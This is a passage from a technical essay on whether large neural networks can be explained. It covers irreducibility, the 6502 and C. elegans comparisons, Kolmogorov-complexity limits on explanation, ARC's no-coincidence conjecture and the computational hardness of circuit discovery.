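Hendrycks and Hiscott define a complex system as one with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components, and with emergent properties that a smaller number of identical components would lack. Large networks plainly fit the first part of this definition. The second part is a more doubtful reason for pessimism about explaining them, because "emergent" has another meaning in complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses it for higher-level properties that people can describe by replacing a high-dimensional mechanism with a few effective variables and a theory of how they behave. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to explain. A skill that appears only in larger models would be emergent by Hendrycks and Hiscott's definition, but by Krakauer and colleagues' definition someone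 would also have to find the simpler description.

Models also often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer from this that components in isolation reveal far less than the organisation between them. The observation does show that testing parts one at a time can mislead, as it did when Wang and colleagues knocked out heads in GPT-2 small and other heads took over. But some of this robustness has a mechanistic explanation. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the contributions of earlier layers in place for later ones to use. An explanation of which parts can substitute for which others would still describe parts and their interactions.

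He, Achterberg and colleagues take a more moderate position in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). They agree that research should begin with behaviour, and give the example of flocking birds, where nobody could discover the rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by studying a bird on its own. But they hold that a full understanding needs all of David Marr's levels, including the physical implementation. Their example supports this well, because although researchers have to watch the flock to find the rule, it explains the flock by describing what each bird does in response to other birds.

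### One run, every input and long interactions

Park makes a different argument, based on computational irreducibility. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting to see. According to the ecologists he quotes, many ecosystems can't be predicted this way with a simplified model, because their relevant features are hard to list in advance, their communities are complex and they can enter entirely new states. Park thinks the same factors probably also apply to an advanced AI agent together with its environment. If the environment is fully known, the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it there. If it isn't, people can make only limited predictions from a coarse-grained model, and knowing the details of the agent's circuits doesn't give them a faster method.

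The answer depends on what one wants to predict. A single forward pass is a poor candidate for irreducibility because it has a fixed number of steps. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 250 million operations. An ordinary laptop can do this in well under a second. Even if no faster method exists, anyone who wants the output for one prompt can run the model.

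The difficulty begins when someone wants to know what the model does on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain, and many models accept prompts far longer than 100 tokens.

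Large networks may still be explainable even though these numbers rule out exhaustive testing. There are also about 10⁵⁰⁰ pairs of 250-digit numbers, and the addition method taught in primary school works for all of them. We know this because each column follows the same rule and passes a carry to the next, so an argument about one column extends to any number of columns. A short explanation can cover this many inputs if the system treats them alike. Whether large networks have such explanations is an open question, although Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, believes that every computational phenomenon has an explanation.

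Long interactions come closer to the automata that Wolfram studied. A language model generates one token at a time and adds each token to the input for the next pass, so the number of steps no longer has a small fixed limit. If a model writes out the rows of Rule 30 without mistakes, predicting the thousandth row it writes is exactly as hard as predicting that row of Rule 30. If Rule 30 is irreducible, so is this part of the model's behaviour, but an account of how the model applies the rule to each row could still be complete.

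Park's argument also covers the environment, which an explanation of the network need not do. Engineers understand a thermostat completely, but they cannot predict when it will switch on and off over a winter without knowing the weather and when people will open the windows. Predicting what harm an AI agent will cause does require knowledge of its surroundings, but an explanation of how the agent responds to its inputs can treat the surroundings as a source of those inputs. The ecologists themselves observe that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight even though they could not have predicted it.

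In the comments on Park's essay, a reader called Erik objects that irreducibility still allows coarse predictions from fine details. Nobody can predict the moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, says that Park's argument would also rule out many useful predictions we make about people from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agrees, but he still worries that a prediction based on a model's internal data may rest on assumptions that fail in an environment where nobody has tested them.

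That worry is reasonable, but it no longer depends on irreducibility. According to another reply in the discussion, almost every science relies on coarse-grained models, which work poorly in new conditions in ecology and fairly well in chemistry. Neural networks resemble ecosystems in being very complicated, but experiments on them are highly reproducible, which makes them more like chemicals.

Park's main historical example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion programme that he describes as an attempt at a causally accurate, predictive model of a brain. He attributes its failure to irreducibility. He also quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who had called the goal of a large-scale simulation "radically premature". But simulating a reducible system would also be premature if people did not yet know enough about it, so the project's failure is weak evidence for Park's explanation.

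### Full access and reusable structure

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to pessimists that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He thinks they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists.

His description is mostly accurate. A forward pass is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Software often chooses the next token at random according to the model's scores, but experimenters can fix or record those choices. The claim that people designed networks is only partly true. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but not the algorithm that training produces, so there is no blueprint for that algorithm.

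Unlimited experiment is the stronger part of the case. Beren, a commenter on Park's essay who has worked in neuroscience, lists what researchers know about a network at the outset, including its full computational graph, its learning algorithm and its training data. They can read every activation and weight at once, change any of them precisely, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. In neuroscience, a similar experiment may involve training mice for months and then taking noisy readings from a tiny fraction of their neurons. (Researchers outside a company may lack some of this access to its models, but that is a restriction on who can look.)

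Another reply is that training may select for reusable structure. A model with a terabyte of parameters has about 8 × 10¹² bits, but there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts. It cannot store a separate answer for each, so it must apply the same operations to many of them. A network that does well on prompts absent from its training data must also be using something that those prompts share with that data.

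Some evidence suggests that this shared structure is not an accident of one training run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across different models among the regularities that a theory should explain. If separately trained networks arrive at similar representations, work on one may save work on the next. But structure that a network reuses may still be hard for people to understand, just as the pattern of Rule 30 is hard to follow although one small rule produces all of it. Reuse makes it likely that there is structure to find, but it does not show that the structure comes in pieces that people can recognise.

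Potts himself accepts that current approaches may not give researchers the insights they need. A well-known experiment on a computer chip shows that researchers can have unlimited access to a system and still fall far short of understanding it if their methods are wrong.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used an almost identical version. An earlier team had photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. It gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second.

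They chose this chip because engineers already understand it at every level. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its internal state or sends something out. It keeps numbers in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method should have pointed towards this description.

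The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

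(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

No transistor specialises in any game. Each of the 186 transistors in the third row belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that only one game happened to need at start-up. Someone who did not know the design might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. The experiment correctly identified causes, but it showed almost nothing about what the parts do.

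The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function had no direct connection with brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real variables, but finding them did not reveal how the processor works.

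This result should concern interpretability researchers, who also disable parts of a network and look for units that track a property of the input. *Trading places* reports that interventions on artificial networks can create "localization illusions", which wrongly tie a function to a particular subnetwork. Researchers can make this mistake even with complete data and exact control.

But the 6502 has an excellent explanation, so the experiment doesn't support the view that such systems are unexplainable. Jonas and Kording blame the approaches they borrowed and suggest two improvements. Lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Interpretability researchers can easily follow the first suggestion by choosing prompts that isolate one task,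 as Wang and colleagues did. The second is harder in a trained network, because nobody knows in advance which components to expect. The chip's designers also built it from standard modules that engineers could reason about, while ordinary training doesn't require a network to have such modules.

### The worm with a known wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986. In September 2026, Sar, Patton and colleagues wrote in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour remains unresolved. This suggests that a nearly complete wiring diagram is not enough to explain behaviour.

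*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of what can be predicted from the wiring. The researchers stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all those possible in the head, and 1,310 pairs passed a strict test for a reliable connection. They then simulated the same stimulations using the wiring diagram and standard assumptions about how neurons work. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have stronger measured ones, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair, scoring below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

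Much of the trouble came from information missing from the diagram. It does not show how strong each connection is, and it does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not wired to. In mutant worms that lack one important form of this signalling, the measurements matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements also improved the match, but not enough.

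Later work from the same laboratory was more successful. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that the researchers trained a model on part of the recorded activity and allowed signals to travel only along known connections. The model predicted the rest of the activity, including responses in neurons without a direct connection to the stimulated one, but it predicted poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring or lifted the restriction. So the wiring matters a great deal, but the trained model itself still needs explaining. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, remarks that the source of the causality is hidden in the model.

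Sar and colleagues used a simulation of the worm's nervous system to look for groups of neurons that respond together. The neurons for forward and backward movement fell largely into separate groups, while those for detecting chemicals and touch were spread over several. This gives a partial account of how the nervous system is organised, but it comes from stimulating a computer model. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, the existing measurements are too few to build a model of the whole worm's behaviour, and they are hard to combine because they come from different animals.

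Simulations of the worm are improving, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reports that models combining its wiring with a simulated body have reproduced specific behaviours. But a simulation can behave realistically even if its mechanism is wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly. They sent signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though real worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the result reveals nothing about either animal, because all the learning took place in the added network.

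The worm is a poor guide to artificial networks in one important respect, because much less is known about its connections. Its wiring diagram is like a network's architecture with most of the weights missing and an unknown number of connections left out. An artificial network's parameters include the strength and sign of every connection, and there are no unrecorded connections. This makes it more like the 6502, for which Jonas and Kording had a complete description. But artificial networks resemble the worm more in their origin, since evolution, like training, produced a working system without producing a description of it. The difference in scale makes the comparison less encouraging. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 37,000 neurons in its MLPs alone, more than a hundred times as many as the worm has in total.

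### Laws at a higher level

Simon and colleagues accept that networks are complex but argue that their complexity hides regularities. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would describe how training works and predict important statistics of the finished network. As evidence, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and simple empirical laws. Under a scaling law, for example, each tenfold increase in a model's parameters cuts the part of its error that depends on size by a roughly constant percentage, over a wide range of sizes. They also point to progress in separating the effects of training settings, and to behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

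Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps, are one of their solvable cases. The smallest has two weights in a row, so an input x produces the output w₂w₁x. The error E depends only on the product p = w₁w₂. If training takes very small steps, each weight changes at a rate that depends on the slope of the error, E′(p), and on the other weight:

dw₁/dt = −E′(p)w₂ and dw₂/dt = −E′(p)w₁.

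During training, w₁² − w₂² never changes, because its rate of change is −2E′(p)w₁w₂ + 2E′(p)w₁w₂ = 0. Suppose the weights start at 4 and 1 and the task requires a product of 56. The difference between the squares starts at 15 and stays at 15, so training finishes with weights of 8 and 7. This is a shortcut, since we can find the final weights without simulating the training. The same law holds for every task this network could learn.

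Real networks are nonlinear and far larger, and Simon and colleagues do not claim to have a complete theory of them. They expect learning mechanics to deal mainly with coarse, aggregate statistics and to favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. They write that it "will not and should not aim to describe everything", since a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that each will help the other.

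A scaling law can forecast how much better a larger model will predict the next word, but it cannot explain why GPT-2 outputs "Mary" rather than "John". Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that simplified explanations leave out edge cases, where the risks often arise. Laws about averages leave them out too. Anyone who needs to know how a model will respond to an unusual prompt still has to run the model on that prompt or find the mechanism that will process it.

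## How short can a faithful explanation be?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against mechanistic explanation partly because they doubt that a paragraph could capture a model whose weights fill terabytes. If a kilobyte of text were enough, they argue in their AI Frontiers essay, engineers could probably make the model vastly smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They think much of a model's complexity handles edge cases that no simple rule gets right, so a compressed explanation leaves those cases out.

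To judge how short an explanation of a network could be, we need to measure the complexity of its behaviour rather than the size of its file. Someone could train a network with a billion parameters to add two single-digit numbers. Its weights would fill gigabytes, but a table of a hundred sums would cover everything it does.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, which Berenstain used to measure how far a pattern can be compressed, also applies to functions. For a function f, K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives f's output for every input. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program in one language will run in another if we add a translator, whose length doesn't depend on the program.

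No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of every function f. Finding a program that computes f proves that K(f) is no larger than that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists. So nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of a large language model, only that it is at most the combined length of the model's weights and the code that runs them.

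The training program, the training data and the random starting values give another upper limit on the length of a complete description, because they are enough to recreate the network. The data usually take up more space than the weights. But if a short program can generate the data, as it can for arithmetic problems, a network with millions of parameters has a complete description only a few pages long. This description doesn't explain how the network adds. Like Rule 30, it is short, but working out its consequences takes a great deal of work. Kolmogorov complexity is the minimum length of an exact description, and an explanation that people can use may have to be longer.

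### What the theorems establish

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalizes the length argument using Kolmogorov complexity. Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. By the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g give different outputs on at least one input. If g matched f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

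The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program, not with the weights, so a paragraph could describe a terabyte network's behaviour exactly if a program one paragraph long could produce that behaviour. And the theorem guarantees only that f and g differ on at least one input, which may never occur or may not matter to anyone.

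Rao measures the difference in two ways. Worst-case error is the largest difference on any input, and expected error is the average difference over the inputs that occur in practice. If a model answers only yes or no, a single mismatch produces the largest possible worst-case error, so every explanation that is too short has that error. Rao also claims that such an explanation must have some expected error, but this is false when the inputs on which f and g differ never occur. The proof addresses that case by assuming that a list of corrections for those inputs would be short, but it might be very long.

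In a further theorem, Rao claims that if the explanation's program is shorter than the mutual information between the model's input and output, its expected error must exceed a certain positive amount. Mutual information here is the number of bits that the output reveals about the input. But suppose that the model copies its input, which is a random string of a million bits, and that the explanation is "copy the input". The output reveals a million bits, but the program is tiny and the error is zero. The mistake is to assume that a program can't pass on more information than its own length.

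Rao's result about random functions also needs correcting. Rao claims that, for a random yes/no function, any explanation slightly shorter than the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. But a shorter explanation could list the correct answers for the first 60% of inputs and answer "no" to the rest. It would get only about 20% of all inputs wrong, because "no" is correct for about half of the remaining 40%. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. It still shows that a random function has no short and accurate explanation, but a trained network is not a random function.

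The length of an explanation can also depend on the number of input variables. If a model's output can't change faster than a certain rate, we can approximate it by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one output for each. With ten divisions per variable, two variables need 100 cubes and a hundred variables need 10¹⁰⁰. The number of cubes is only an upper limit on the length required, though Rao takes it to show why models with many inputs are hard to explain. The average of a hundred numbers also changes slowly, but it can be described exactly in one line.

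An explanation can be much shorter if it covers only inputs near a particular one. Within a small enough neighbourhood the output barely changes, so a single number approximates it well. Rao's argument that short explanations also suffice for larger neighbourhoods is less convincing, because it assumes that a program can return the right value for each small region without storing those values.

### A rule with exceptions

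A small example shows how length and error can trade off. Suppose a system takes a 20-digit binary number and answers yes to odd numbers and no to even ones, except for 100 randomly scattered numbers, where it gives the opposite answer. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Assume that writing the odd-or-even rule as a program takes 200 bits and listing each exception takes 20 bits.

| Description | Length in bits | Inputs wrong |
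|---|---|---|
| Table of every answer | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Rule and all 100 exceptions | 2,200 | 0 |
| Rule and 50 exceptions | 1,200 | 50 |
| Rule alone | 200 | 100 |

The rule alone is right about 99.99% of the time, but the exceptions take up about 90% of the exact description. A more efficient code could shorten the list of exceptions from 2,000 bits to about 1,475, but if the exceptions have no pattern, the list can hardly be shortened further. The complexity gap theorem implies that any much shorter description must be wrong somewhere.

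The figure of 99.99% assumes that every number is equally likely to come up. If a third of the questions people ask are about the exceptions, the rule alone is wrong a third of the time. A single exception may also matter a great deal. If one is a code that opens a bank vault, a description that omits it is useless to the bank, however accurate otherwise. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short explanation can leave out exactly the dangerous cases, but once such a case is known, adding it takes only 20 bits.

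Language models store many facts that are like these exceptions. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of a million people. Ignoring leap years, each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so together they take about a megabyte, even if we already have the list of names. No exact description can be much shorter, because one person's birthday doesn't help us predict another's.

The mechanism that retrieves the birthdays may still be short to describe. The model might recognise the name, use it to select a stored date and write that date out, in the same way for all million people. We could understand this completely and leave the dates in a table, just as we can understand how a telephone directory works without memorising the numbers. So even when a full explanation is far too long to remember, we may need to understand only a small part of it.

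This depends on the network storing the facts at least roughly separately from the mechanism that retrieves them. If it retrieves each birthday in a different way, the explanation has to list a million procedures as well as a million dates.

### The computational no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center is more optimistic about finding explanations than Hendrycks and Hiscott, drawing on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. The reason could be an informal argument that makes the fact unsurprising, and need not be a proof.

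Researchers at the Center turned this idea into a precise conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The setting is a reversible circuit, a network of simple gates whose every step can be undone. It takes a string of 3n bits and returns another string of 3n bits. The circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which receives C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), such that:

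- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π of polynomial length for which V accepts;
- for 99% of random circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

The advice π plays the part of the explanation. To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that a random circuit shuffles its inputs completely at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

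(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this probability is about 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each chosen from the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. There are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits for n = 20, so we would not expect even one of them to have the property by luck. But some do. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The idea behind the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure of this kind, which a short piece of advice can describe.

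One input that violates P is enough to prove that a circuit lacks it, but proving that a circuit has P may require checking every input. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever "yes" answers to a type of problem have short proofs, "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does the Center. The 99% avoids this problem by allowing V to make some mistakes. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having P. V can accept every circuit of this type, including those without P, because such circuits are rare.

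### Objections and tests

In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader cites Wolfram's computational irreducibility and objects that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, an arbitrary automaton may stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, replies that the principle does not cover such cases. If specifying a case takes 10 bits and something happens in 1% of cases, we should expect about 10 examples among the 1,024 possibilities, and none of them needs a special reason. The principle instead concerns a property P so improbable that we should expect no examples by chance.

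This answers the automaton example, but the reader also argues that any system for expressing informal reasons will have blind spots, as Gödel showed systems of formal proof do. This objection is harder to dismiss, although the reader does not show that the blind spots include circuits that have property P but no suitable advice.

There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that in informal experiments, small reversible circuits with the property had structure that made the reason obvious, but large circuits may be different. Researchers proved an earlier version of the principle, about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce, but the Center considered the setting too simple for the result to be interesting. The Center acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture about circuits is false.

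*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, shows that under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies one in which the 99% can be as close to 100% as we like. The checking program may then take much longer to run. The post gives this as a reason for some doubt and leans towards the conjecture being false, while a reply from the Center calls the stronger version plausible. A proof either way seems unlikely soon. Disproving the conjecture would prove that NP and coNP differ, a famous open problem, and Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

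Random circuits are also a long way from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, try to bring the two closer. They first ask when a network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs, since otherwise a striking pattern might not be a coincidence. The answer depends on the network's nonlinear step, σ. If two inputs have uncorrelated values in one layer of a very wide network, their correlation in the next is

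(average of σ)² / (average of σ²),

where both averages are over a standard bell curve. When σ replaces negative numbers with zero, this is 1/π, or about 0.32, and the correlation keeps growing in later layers. When σ is tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, the average of σ is 0 and the outputs become nearly independent.

Dunbar and Aaronson then conjecture that advice can explain why, in a random tanh network, no input made up of n values of −1 or 1 produces n negative outputs. As worded, this property seems too common for V to reject 99% of random networks. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing only negative outputs. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, and V must accept all of them. Restricting the property to the first half of the outputs could avoid this problem, because about 2^(n/2) inputs should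 then violate the property by chance.

They also acknowledge that, in their setting, they can show only that the dependence between a network's outputs shrinks polynomially with its width. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) proves that it is exponentially small for reversible circuits. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If the original conjecture is false, they say, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models. That would be a reason for pessimism but not a proof, because training does not choose networks at random.

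### One property or the whole function

A single circuit can satisfy both Rao's theorem and the Center's conjecture, because the theorem is about reproducing a circuit's whole function and the conjecture is about explaining one surprising property of it. Suppose that a circuit scrambles its first 2n bits in a way that has no short description, and flips its last bit. An input that ends in zeros then produces an output that ends in a one, so the circuit has property P. That sentence is a complete explanation of why the circuit has P, and we can check it by following one wire. But by the complexity gap theorem, no short description can reproduce all of the circuit's outputs.

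The length of a faithful explanation can depend on how much of the model's behavior it has to cover. Someone who wants to know why a language model never reveals a certain password may need only a short account of one mechanism, even if an account of everything the model writes would be enormous.

But explaining a single property can also take a lot of space. The Alignment Research Center wants to explain why a trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would. One reader asked whether it would be enough to say that the network has learned a compressed lookup table. The Center replied that its best guess is an explanation that models the network's activations and includes the regularities it has learned, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack". The reader thinks most of a language model's performance comes from this sort of knowledge. If so, stored facts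 could take up most of the explanation. The Center's surprise accounting measures this length in bits.

The conjecture allows for this, because advice of polynomial length can be longer than the circuit it explains. Neyman suspects that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size would be enough. For a terabyte network, that could still mean terabytes of explanation. The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to read it. The Center wants computers to use such explanations to detect when a network behaves normally for an abnormal reason, and to estimate the probability of rare failures. When Neyman published the conjecture, the Center had not worked on it directly for a while. *Competing with sampling* describes the Center's move in 2025 to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling.

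Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right that no paragraph will explain a frontier model, even if the no-coincidence principle is true. The principle would only guarantee that a suitable explanation exists and that a computer could check it in reasonable time, not that anyone could find it.

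## How hard is an explanation to find, and is there only one?

Even if a network has a short explanation, someone has to find it among a very large number of candidates. Suppose any set of neurons could be the circuit we want. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, such sets, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Limiting the search to sets of at most ten neurons leaves about 1.9 × 10¹³, which would take about 225 days to test. Language models have far more possible circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs, and a model with 410 million parameters has 80,581 of these connections, so the number of possible circuits has more than 24,000 digits.

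A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order a list of 100 names, but a computer can sort the list almost instantly, because comparing names two at a time lets it rule out nearly all the orderings without checking each one. Computational complexity theory studies which searches have shortcuts like this.

### What makes a search hard

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions we can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give us one for all those problems, and most researchers think no such method exists.

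An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if the difficulty comes from a quantity that stays small in practice. Suppose we want a circuit of k = 10 neurons in a network of n = 1,000,000. A method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a billion, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10⁶⁰. A problem that has a method of the faster kind is called fixed-parameter tractable. Theorists believe fixed-parameter intractable problems have no such method.

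We might also settle for a circuit that is close to the smallest. A problem is inapproximable if no polynomial-time method can guarantee even that. This depends on how close the circuit has to be, so a problem can be inapproximable by one standard and not by another.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out which of these descriptions fit the search for circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, and defined a circuit as a set of neurons. Their basic query is to find, for a given network, input and size limit u, at most u neurons that give the same output as the whole network on that input when we remove all the others. The query is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but we can check a proposed answer quickly, in this case by running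 the circuit once.

A made-up example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agency needs to cover six languages with as few translators as possible.

| Translator | Languages |
|---|---|
| Ana | Arabic, Czech, Danish |
| Ben | Greek, Hindi, Korean |
| Cara | Arabic, Greek |
| Dev | Czech, Hindi |
| Eve | Danish, Korean |

We can turn this into a network with a neuron for each translator, a neuron for each language and one output neuron. The input turns on all five translator neurons. A language neuron comes on if at least one of its translators is on, and the output comes on if all six languages are on. A circuit that keeps the output on must therefore contain the output neuron, every language neuron and enough translators to cover the languages. The 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, and 11 of them keep the output on. The smallest of these has nine neurons, and its only translators are Ana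 and Ben.

Anyone with a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every network could use it to solve the agency's problem for any number of translators and languages. That problem, known as set cover, is NP-hard, so finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard too. Adolfi and colleagues prove most of their results by linking circuit queries to known hard problems in this way.

The translator network has very few layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the query stays fixed-parameter intractable even when the depth, the largest weight, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit we want are all small.

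They also show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Nor can any guarantee one within whatever percentage of the smallest we choose, even if we allow more computing time for smaller percentages. Weaker guarantees may still be possible, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary. Using randomness or allowing a few mistakes doesn't remove the difficulty. But the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a method could make more mistakes than the theorem allows and still be right about nearly all of them.

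The query is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because checking even one proposed circuit may require trying every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a dataset and fail elsewhere.

### Which questions are easier

Their analysis covers many other queries, some of which do have fast methods.

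| What we ask for | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that is enough by itself | NP-complete | Thought to be harder than NP-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Open |
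| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |
| Whether removing up to k neurons from a chosen group can change the output | Manageable if the group is small | Manageable if the group and the number of input units are both small |

Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit in the fourth row quasi-minimal. A simple way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one after another until the output changes, then put the last one back. If we remove Cara from the translator network, the output stays on. If we then remove Ana, nobody covers Arabic and the output turns off. The circuit with Ana, Ben, Dev and Eve is therefore quasi-minimal, with Ana as the essential neuron, even though Dev and Eve are unnecessary. Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because they may contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

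ACDC, a widely used automatic method, similarly tests one component or connection at a time and removes it if this has little effect on the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones reliably. The toy network that computes h₁ − 2h₂ shows another weakness of removing parts one at a time. When both inputs are on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. Removing h₁ changes the output to −2 and removing h₂ changes it to 2, so the procedure would keep both, even though removing both leaves the output at 0.

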